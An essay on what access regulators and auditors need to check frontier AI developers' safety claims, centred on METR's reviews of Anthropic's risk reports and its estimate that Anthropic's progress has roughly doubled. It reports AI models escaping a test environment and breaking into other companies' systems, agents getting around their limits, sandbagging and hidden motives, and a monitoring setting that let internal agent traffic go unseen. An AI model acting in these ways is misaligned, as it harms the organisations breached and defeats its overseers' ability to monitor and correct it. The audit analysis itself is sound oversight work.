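Old definitions are easy to keep, and Anthropic already publishes old versions of its policy, about half of them with the changes marked. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target dates of goals that the company has completed or changed. But a regulator needs its own copies, and should read them instead of relying on the developer's summary. On its website, Anthropic described neither of the April edits as a significant change to the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it wrote that the new definition of the threshold involved "some substantive changes".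 Companies that change their accounting methods often have to restate earlier years' results. Regulators could similarly require a developer that changes a threshold to judge its next few models against both the old wording and the new.

Logs are the hardest to recreate. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it has not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again. Investigators may therefore need to reconstruct an acceleration months after it began, which would require the company to have kept dated compute, staffing and usage records from the start.

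Anthropic's newest commitment shows how specific these records must be. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. To check this in a year, a regulator would need to know when Anthropic considered each model finished and when anyone first used it for such work. It would also need the definition of such work that applied on 30 November, including whether fixing a bug in the training code counts.

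## The access needed to check each kind of claim

To check Anthropic's claim about its 14-day wait, a regulator would need access to the company's records and probably to the people who kept them. Anyone with an account who is willing to keep trying can check whether a released model will help write malware.

The kinds of access can be roughly ordered by how much the developer has to reveal: public information, ordinary use of the model, the model without its safeguards, reasoning traces and logs, weights and training checkpoints, training data and code, internal deployment records, and private interviews with staff. Access to the later items doesn't replace access to the earlier ones. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour.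 An evaluator whose access to the model itself is limited to queries will struggle to find one, even after seeing all the training data.

Refuting a claim usually takes less access than becoming confident in it, because one successful attempt to elicit a capability or bypass a safeguard proves more than many failed attempts.

### Without the developer's help

Developers publish little about how they make their models. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 describes the training data as a mix of public web pages, data from third parties and paid contractors, data from users who agreed to share it, and data Anthropic generated itself. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave the company a score of 1 for disclosing how it acquires data. But nobody could tell from the system card's description whether the data included the answers to a benchmark, or whether Anthropic had removed papers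 on dangerous pathogens.

Outsiders can estimate a company's computing power from satellite images and electricity permits, because the power a data centre draws limits how many chips it can run. To use invented figures, if a site draws 300 megawatts and each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site has 150,000 to 200,000 chips. That range is fairly narrow, but outsiders still can't tell what the chips are doing. A training run on 16,000 chips, the number Microsoft used for MAI-Base-2, would take about a tenth of the site's power at most, and from outside it would look much the same as serving customers. No one seems to have published an estimate of training compute for any 2026 frontier model whose developer keeps the weights private.

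When an AI model breaks into another organisation's systems, the victim's logs can contain evidence that the developer has missed. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not noticed these incidents at first. However, victims usually see only that someone broke in. Regulators need the developer's records to establish which model did it, what instructions it had, and how often other runs came close. A regulator that relied on victims would also miss failures that stayed inside the company.

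Anyone with an account can test a released model, which may be enough to refute a claim about its capabilities or safeguards. But a tester looks much like an attacker, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers may fear losing their accounts or facing legal action for good-faith safety tests. The product can also change from one day to the next, because companies adjust the filters, tools and hidden instructions around a model without changing the model itself. Ordinary users can't test unreleased models.

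### Special access to the model

Evaluators need access to a model without its safeguards to tell whether it can't do something or merely refuses to. A developer can switch off the classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs) or provide a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse.

Evaluators learn most when they can test both the public product and the same model without its safeguards. Suppose the unprotected model completes a dangerous task in 40% of attempts and the public product in 2%. The safeguards then prevent 95% of the successes. An evaluator who had only the product could not tell whether the 2% resulted from strong safeguards or a weak model. The difference matters because someone who breaks the safeguards gains little if the model is weak.

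The UK AI Security Institute gets access of this kind. It tests some models before their release. According to Charnock and colleagues' paper on external access, OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of their safeguard classifiers, along with details such as known vulnerabilities and the scores that the classifiers assign. A tester who sees the scores can tell which of two failed requests came closer to getting through and improve that one, whereas an ordinary user learns only that both failed.

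Few evaluators get that much access. According to Brundage and colleagues, most had only the same access as the public in December 2025, and those with more depended on the companies' goodwill.

Some evaluators also get reasoning traces, which contain the model's written reasoning. A trace can show whether the model failed because it misread the task, ran out of tokens or decided not to help. Traces are less useful as evidence of good intentions, because newer models may recognise that they are being tested without writing it down.

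Log-probabilities also let evaluators measure rare behaviour with far fewer samples. They give the probability, on a logarithmic scale, that the model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model would answer "yes" once in 10,000 times when asked whether it would sabotage a task. Evaluators who can only sample answers would need tens of thousands of attempts to detect this reliably. With log-probabilities, they could read the rate from a single attempt, because the log-probability of "yes" would be ln 0.0001, or −9.2. For longer answers, they add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens. The total gives the probability of that exact wording, so it understates how often the model would give the same answer in any wording.

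Logs of real use show what a model does outside tests. Suppose a developer claims its agents try to get around their limits in fewer than one session in 10,000. If the true rate is one in 10,000, an auditor must check about 30,000 random sessions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The auditor also has to choose the sessions, since a developer could leave out the bad ones.

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Because of the scale of the work, they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also couldn't query the model involved, so they couldn't rerun it to test their explanations of its behaviour.

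### Is querying enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and read outputs. Auditors can't try every possible input, so their results depend on which ones they think of. They also can't study a model separately from its filters or rely on the model's own explanations, which often don't match how it reached its answer.

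White-box access means full access to the model's weights and internal activity. It allows auditors to use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. With gradients, auditors can search step by step for a prompt that defeats the safeguards instead of guessing. They can also train the model a little further, which is called fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If a capability appears after so little training, the model probably already had it.

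White-box access can also provide evidence that a behaviour is absent. Casper and colleagues consider a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only compare the answers given to different users. White-box access also lets the auditor train a classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information, though a better classifier might still find it.

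Black-box tests also have advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that it works for any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system would actually behave. Auditors can also use some white-box methods without access to the model's weights. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed one.

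Queries are often enough to show that a model has a capability, but I think Casper and colleagues are right that they are not enough to check claims that something is absent, such as a dangerous capability or a hidden aim. The evidence for white-box methods, however, comes mostly from open models. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator appeared to have tested a closed model with full white-box access, so nobody knows how much more such access would reveal about the most capable models.

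A regulator can't tell from a model's weights how it came to behave as it does. Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saves during training, can help. If a model began to pass its alignment tests at the same checkpoint where it learned to recognise them, its alignment may not have improved. With the training data and code, a regulator can check whether the model saw the test questions and whether its training rewarded cheating. Only someone with these materials could properly check Anthropic's argument that the details of its training make hidden misalignment less likely.

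### Company records and staff

Even an auditor with full access to one model could be looking at the wrong one. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". A developer has many models, including research models, versions customised for particular clients, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An audit could correctly find that the flagship product is under control while a riskier model runs inside the company.

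To check claims about internal risk, an auditor needs a list of all major models, the date staff first used each one, the permissions each one had, the sessions the monitors covered, and what happened after each alert. Some faults are visible only in the live systems. For example, while working inside Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting made the company's software misclassify traffic from internal agents, so its monitors would probably miss that traffic. A copy of the monitoring system built for outside testers might not have had that fault.

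An auditor could measure the pace of development without seeing any weights if they could query every model, including unreleased ones, and knew when the company finished each one. To find out why the pace changed, the auditor would need records of the company's computing, staffing and AI use.

Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Staff can point an auditor to the few documents that matter and explain how the company really makes decisions. For instance, a record might show that a safety committee approved a release on a Tuesday, while an engineer remembers that the company had already promised the model to customers the day before.

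The interviews need to be private, because few employees will criticise a manager who is present. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues list among the risks developers see that employees may tell evaluators about concerns they haven't raised with management. For a regulator, this is one of the main benefits. Employees can also misremember, bear grudges or own shares in the company, so an auditor should use interviews mainly to decide which records to request.

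### From access to assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which describe how confident an auditor can be after a given amount of access and work. They also estimate costs, but call these estimates highly uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | What an audit could detect | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Queries to several versions for weeks or a few months, with safeguards on and off; some documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
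| 2: moderate | Months of work with some model internals, sampled logs, compute records and staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Years of work with the weights, training data, all relevant records and staff | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
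| 4: very high | Continuous checks by several teams, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to be practical by the middle of that year and thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 with enough investment. Some of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, so they have an interest in demand for audits but also know from experience what evaluators can't see.

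Under this scheme, METR's ten days of querying Claude Opus 5.5 could provide limited assurance at most. Checking a claim that development hasn't accelerated probably requires level 3 if the company has a reason to hide something, because an auditor at level 2 could miss an entire unreleased model.

### What access costs

Deeper access creates more ways for secrets to leak. Someone who sees enough log-probabilities can work out details of a model's architecture, and a list of weaknesses in the safeguards would help an attacker. Evaluators who work for several developers might also unintentionally pass ideas between them.

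Other industries limit this with cooling-off periods. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue in their paper on embedded assessments that evaluators under strict rules could be less of a risk to trade secrets than employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival. That seems right for research ideas, but it is less reassuring for safeguards, because an evaluator's job is to collect the safeguards' weaknesses in one place.

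Vetting evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks, and the most thorough audits might require government security clearances. But vetting can give the company under inspection too much control. The International Atomic Energy Agency needs a state's consent to each inspector it sends, partly to protect industrial secrets. A developer with the same right could turn away its best-informed critics, so it would be better for a government to do the vetting. Clearances would also shrink an already small pool of evaluators, and Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team.

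Developers also worry about lawsuits, and may fear that a court will order them to hand over an evaluator's notes. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report.

Evaluators need a lot of computing time. At a hypothetical price of $20 per attempt, 3,000 attempts at a single task would cost $60,000, and a thorough evaluation covers many tasks. White-box methods also need hardware that can hold the whole model, which is usually the developer's own. A developer that provides the computing time can therefore limit how thoroughly evaluators test, unless the two agree on an amount in advance.

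Evaluators also often have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In so little time, evaluators can rarely build new tests or rerun ones that went wrong, and they would struggle to use deeper access. With a longer window, though, the developer may keep changing the model during testing. Developers could give evaluators early checkpoints to prepare their tests on, and reserve the last days for the final version.

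### Ways to check without revealing everything

Developers can reduce the risk of leaks by having evaluators work on company premises, as Anthropic and OpenAI promised to do in autumn 2026. On-site access is the most mature option. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its inspectors get a lockable room and can read the relevant systems but not alter them. In American patent cases, experts examine the other side's source code on secured computers and can't take copies away. AI developers could give evaluators similar access to weights and logs. Working on site also avoids sending login details over the internet, where thieves could steal them.

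Evaluators need to keep their tests secret. If they run them on a developer's computers, the developer could copy the questions and train its next model to pass. A secure enclave is meant to protect both the developer and the evaluator. It is a protected part of a chip that hides data even from the machine's owner and can certify which program it is running. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the test, and only the agreed results come out. OpenMined, which builds tools for this purpose, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. The method must become more efficient before evaluators can use it on frontier models.

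Cryptography could show that the model people use is the one auditors tested. The developer would first publish a commitment to the weights, such as a cryptographic hash. With each answer, it would supply a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that those weights produced that answer. Anyone could check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. The proof would not show that the model is safe or that the company has no other models, and it would cover filters and hidden instructions only if the developer committed to those as well. Brundage and colleagues say such proofs still require too much computation to be practical at scale.

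An easier alternative is to send the same prompts to the audited model and the public one and compare the statistical patterns in their answers. This might catch a swapped model, but researchers don't yet know how small a change it can detect.

The hardest claim to prove is that no hidden model exists. Compute accounting tracks what a company's chips were doing, to show that little capacity was left for secret training runs. The accounts would have to be very complete. If a company has 100,000 chips and can account for 98% of their time over a year, the missing 2% is 730,000 chip-days. Microsoft's run of 38 days on 16,000 chips used 608,000, so the company could have trained a similar model in the gap, assuming similar chips. Proof of training, a way to demonstrate that a declared run produced a given model, would make the accounts harder to fake, but it is still being researched. Until it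 works, auditors will have to rely on invoices, spot checks and employees who are willing to talk.

### The least access that could refute each claim

No single observation can refute a judgement that overall risk is low, so for that judgement the table gives the access a regulator could use to refute one of the factual claims behind it.

| Claim | Least access that could refute it | Example of a refutation | Further access needed for confidence |
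|---|---|---|---|
| A capability is below a threshold | Ordinary use, if the safeguards don't block the test; otherwise queries to a version without safeguards | The model repeatedly completes tasks that meet the threshold | Reasoning traces, fine-tuning and weights, with enough time and computing |
| The safeguards work | Ordinary use for a public product; monitoring records for internal use | A jailbreak that works reliably, or an internal agent that the monitors never covered | The model with and without safeguards, the classifiers themselves, and logs that the auditor selects |
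| Overall risk is low | Internal deployment records, including permissions and incidents | An agent had access that the risk report says it lacked | Weights, training data and code, and private interviews |
| Development has not accelerated past a stated rate | For the pace, queries to every major model, including unreleased ones, and their completion dates; for the part due to AI, records of computing, staffing and AI use as well | Scores rise faster than the stated rate for the stated period, and growth in computing and staff can't explain it | Compute accounting with little time missing, a history of the main research advances, and private interviews |

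## What METR found when it checked Anthropic's claims

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk several times since 2025, and its access grew from draft documents and interviews to eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. In October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but it became more critical of how the company supported and worded its claims. For the latest review, the public can see little of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

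### The sabotage report of 2025

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report covered nine ways sabotage could happen. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, poison the training data of later models, or keep itself running inside the company without permission.

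Anthropic made three general claims that counted against all nine. It said Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes, and could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks. It also said the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, a review by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. METR also asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions that the report's argument seemed to depend on. It then asked follow-up questions, for instance about how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle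 about the report.

METR's main disagreement was about hidden motives. Anthropic's second claim concerned complex tasks, but METR thought a model might act on a simple bad motive as if by instinct, without needing to write anything down. Anthropic's tests might not reveal such a motive. METR still considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. METR and Anthropic also disagreed about sandbagging. Anthropic argued that a model would gain little by hiding its abilities, because people would then use it less and trust it with less. METR replied that a model might hide them while it waited for a better opportunity.

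METR's review improved the report before the public saw it. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic dealt with many of them, and the published review lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, including some new ones.

Anthropic had also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. These were small, and Anthropic marked each one in the text. They covered matters such as how the company filters training data and how its models differ between generations. METR thought the redactions struck a reasonable balance. The only two that mattered to its assessment were an estimate of the increase in effective compute used to train Opus 4 and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with METR.

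A dishonest company could have passed this review. METR relied on documents from Anthropic and on written and spoken answers from Anthropic's staff. The checklist helps a little, because it asks directly about matters a company could otherwise leave out, and a false answer would be a lie. But METR was unable to publish Anthropic's answers, so employees who knew the truth would have had no chance to notice a false one.

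### Acceleration before full automation

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that argument in May. Its objections to the staff survey included the small sample and the miscounted answer. It also said its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

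More fundamentally, Anthropic's argument did not cover what could happen before AI automated research completely. If AI made every researcher twice as productive, and the company progressed twice as fast as a result, it would still need all its researchers, so its research would not count as automated. But a dangerous capability that had been two years away would then be one year away, leaving a year less to build safeguards.

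METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because of later evidence, and would probably have rejected it based on the report alone. METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answer options, and other measures that would give earlier warning of faster progress.

METR published two versions of this review. The original assesses the report as Anthropic first supplied it, and the updated one accounts for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. METR recommends using the original. In March, METR (2026) had also reviewed both the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and the 3 March revision. Reviewing both versions is good practice, because a miscounted answer could otherwise disappear from the record once the company corrected it.

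In the updated review, METR also noted that the February report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. This included Anthropic's internal tests of AI research skills, its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey, which the report only summarised. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold this evidence.

In July, METR's Thomas Kwa tried to work out the speed-up from one figure published by Anthropic. The company's contributors had merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean eight times as much research. In a simple invented example, a researcher's output depends on code with an exponent of 1/3 and on everything else with an exponent of 2/3. With everything else unchanged, eight times the code would double the output, because the cube root of 8 is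 2.

Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that a line of code was as good and as concise as one written before 2025. If agents need twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold increase in code is really fourfold, and output in the example rises by a factor of only 1.6. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. Settling the question would require looking at Anthropic's internal data.

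### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR checked Anthropic's claims from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, or roughly 27 person-weeks. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon stop it.

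Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and the amount its agents had spent on those tasks. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what else it saw:

- the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute in many areas of the company's work
- headcount, and which staff Anthropic credited with which advances
- internal surveys of how much AI sped up each team
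- lines of code, and spending on AI agents over time
- internal documents about research that AI had done on its own

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews covered a wide range of topics, which were fixed in advance and excluded particularly sensitive ones. Two Anthropic employees met the METR team often, collected data for it and ran analyses. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring AI's effect on the company's research.

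This gave METR expert help, but it also meant that much of the information passed through a few people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying that its pipeline of information was "relatively narrow" and that Anthropic denied a small number of its requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore could not rerun the benchmarks to check Anthropic's scores.

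The assessment comes closest to the second level on Brundage and colleagues' scale of assurance. At that level, a company intent on fraud could probably still deceive the auditor.

Anthropic also dropped one of the planned checks about halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check was meant to examine how the company divided its computing between improving capabilities and improving safety. A regulator could hardly allow this, since a company could then cancel any check that was going badly.

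METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### About twice as fast

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's chart shows a recent rate of about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

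Unreleased models account for the difference between METR's 1.9 and the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Three of these models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. An unreleased model has no launch date, so METR used the day most Anthropic employees got access to it.

Press accounts give several ranges for METR's result, which measure different things.

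| Range | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95% confidence interval for the main analysis, which allows for error in each model's score |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The results of other reasonable ways to analyse the same scores |
| 1.3 to 3 | METR's overall judgement, which also draws on interviews and redacted data |

The last range reflects METR's statement that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It is not a confidence interval, although Mowshowitz labels it as one. Most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the project shared the central judgement of about 2.

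The second range is so wide because nobody knows how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. A model that begins to solve the hardest tasks has improved only slightly if they are slightly harder than the next hardest, but a lot if they are far harder. Brinsa reports that METR found most of the alternative assumptions about this distribution fit the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone are therefore weak evidence against a speed-up much smaller or much larger than 1.9.

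METR's estimate also fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A regulator comparing companies would need to know which is right, and couldn't tell from Anthropic's data without similar data from the other developers.

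### Other ways to draw the line

METR published the chart of scores, so outsiders could at least try other trend lines. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart several times. METR's trend mixes different families of models, and Claude Mythos Preview scored so much better than the Opus models around it that dprkay suspects a one-time jump. If the trend line includes a jump at that point, the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the slope before it. Adding a ten-week delay after the jump, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raises the ratio to 1.69.

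Both figures are lower than 1.9 but still amount to a substantial acceleration. dprkay concludes that METR is right about the current rate of roughly 2, but that the speed-up was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026. dprkay also acknowledges that the whole pattern could be noise, since the error bars are very large.

nostalgebraist suggests that reasoning training simply reached Anthropic a year late. This explanation doesn't depend on the internal scores, because the bend also appears in the ordinary ECI for the company's public models. METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but it attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI. If the slope was the same at both times, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew, which would be quite a coincidence. dprkay's version avoids this coincidence because it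 has the speed-up itself growing during 2026.

METR has some evidence for that version. Its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further. METR lists these signs among the reasons its estimate could be too low.

It also gives reasons why the estimate could be too high, including the index's focus on tasks that a computer can check. Naam, who doubts that such benchmarks reflect real work, complains that Anthropic has not released internal data as detailed as OpenAI's. METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks and is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to broader ones. That limit seems right. Anthropic's models are probably learning to solve gradable problems about twice as fast as before, but their ability to choose a research direction could be improving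 at a quite different rate.

METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so they do not appear to have gone looking for this result. They explain in the summary that one would be surprising because progress tends to have diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. Other inputs would probably have had to grow remarkably fast to double the pace of progress.

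### How much of it AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had access to Anthropic's compute figures, so outsiders have some reason to trust this conclusion, though they can't check it. The finding removes the most obvious explanation other than AI, but leaves others, such as more staff and better ideas from people.

The interviews gave evidence for several explanations. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring. A third researcher's answer appears in the public report as "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]", so readers can't tell which explanation other than AI that researcher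 favors.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort, by clicking an emoji, and because individual gains don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

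METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. They told METR that AI mostly helps people do research and can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though they saw "signs of life".

One way to interpret the 80% is as AI's share of the extra speed. If Anthropic progresses 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra speed is 0.9, and AI supplies 80% of that, or 0.72. Without AI, the company would progress 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI would have sped it up by a factor of 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. The table repeats the calculation for other values in METR's overall range.

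| Overall speed-up | Speed-up without AI | Factor due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.7 | 1.34 | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 2.1 |

On this interpretation, AI alone has doubled Anthropic's pace only if the overall speed-up is about 2.7 or more, which is near the top of METR's range. But if research is getting harder, and Anthropic would have slowed to 0.8 times its old pace without AI, then an overall speed-up of 1.9 means that AI has made it about 2.4 times as fast.

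### Where Anthropic and METR differ

METR's figures don't contradict Anthropic's September statement, in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, that it saw no sustained twofold speed-up due to AI. METR's central estimate of the total speed-up is just under twofold, and the part due to AI is probably smaller. METR also had more recent data, since Model 4 finished training around the time of Anthropic's statement or after it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic did report a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the same system card.

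Anthropic and METR differ mainly over what a company should say when it is close to the threshold. Anthropic asked whether its measures showed a twofold speed-up, while METR asked whether one was plausible. Because the estimate was just below 2 and had a wide margin of error, a twofold speed-up was plausible but not shown. A threshold meant as an early warning should depend on METR's question, because a company that waits for proof will get the warning late.

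METR was more critical of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. Benzinga (2026) reported that, in the report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not believe AI had doubled the pace. Anthropic also said it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the amount of new and sometimes alarming information in the report, presuming that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

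METR could test that presumption because it also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the private version put Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration just below a factor of 2, while the public version said "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic privately considered its estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa also reports that METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

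The public sentence was misleading, though it may well have been true, because readers could not tell whether the speed-up was 1.2 or 1.97 and did not learn that Anthropic thought it might have passed 2. A regulator could prevent this fairly easily by requiring companies to publish an estimate and a range whenever they say they are below a threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, concludes, as Anthropic did, that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, whereas Anthropic had said in July that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's two conclusions are consistent, since a warning should come while the risk is still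 low.

METR's Ajeya Cotra went further than the review. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that, on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. The main disagreement was then about when. The date matters because a company that realises months late that it has crossed a threshold will have spent those months with weaker precautions than it promised.

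### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR kept the right to disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing information. The findings did depend on it, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic still left METR free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

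METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

The missing details on bottlenecks matter a great deal to a regulator. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new ideas would stop further progress in the next 12 months, so the acceleration could increase. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in its current view. An outside expert might spot an obstacle that METR missed, or confirm that there is none, but not without seeing the evidence.

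METR complained that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". In 2025 it could tell readers that Anthropic's redactions were small and reasonable, but this time it recorded Anthropic's reasons for the redactions without endorsing them. METR needs companies' permission to do its assessments, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

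ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer. He wrote that METR had reached its conclusions with complete independence and that many of them matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he thought Anthropic was right to make them. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

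McCandlish's argument is strong for evidence about methods. If one change in training produced much of the gain, every rival would like to know which. The argument is weaker for evidence such as survey answers or research staff growth, which would help outsiders judge the cause but be of little use to competitors. Anthropic could also let a second evaluator read the full report and publish only whether it agrees with METR. That would give the public a second opinion without revealing any methods.

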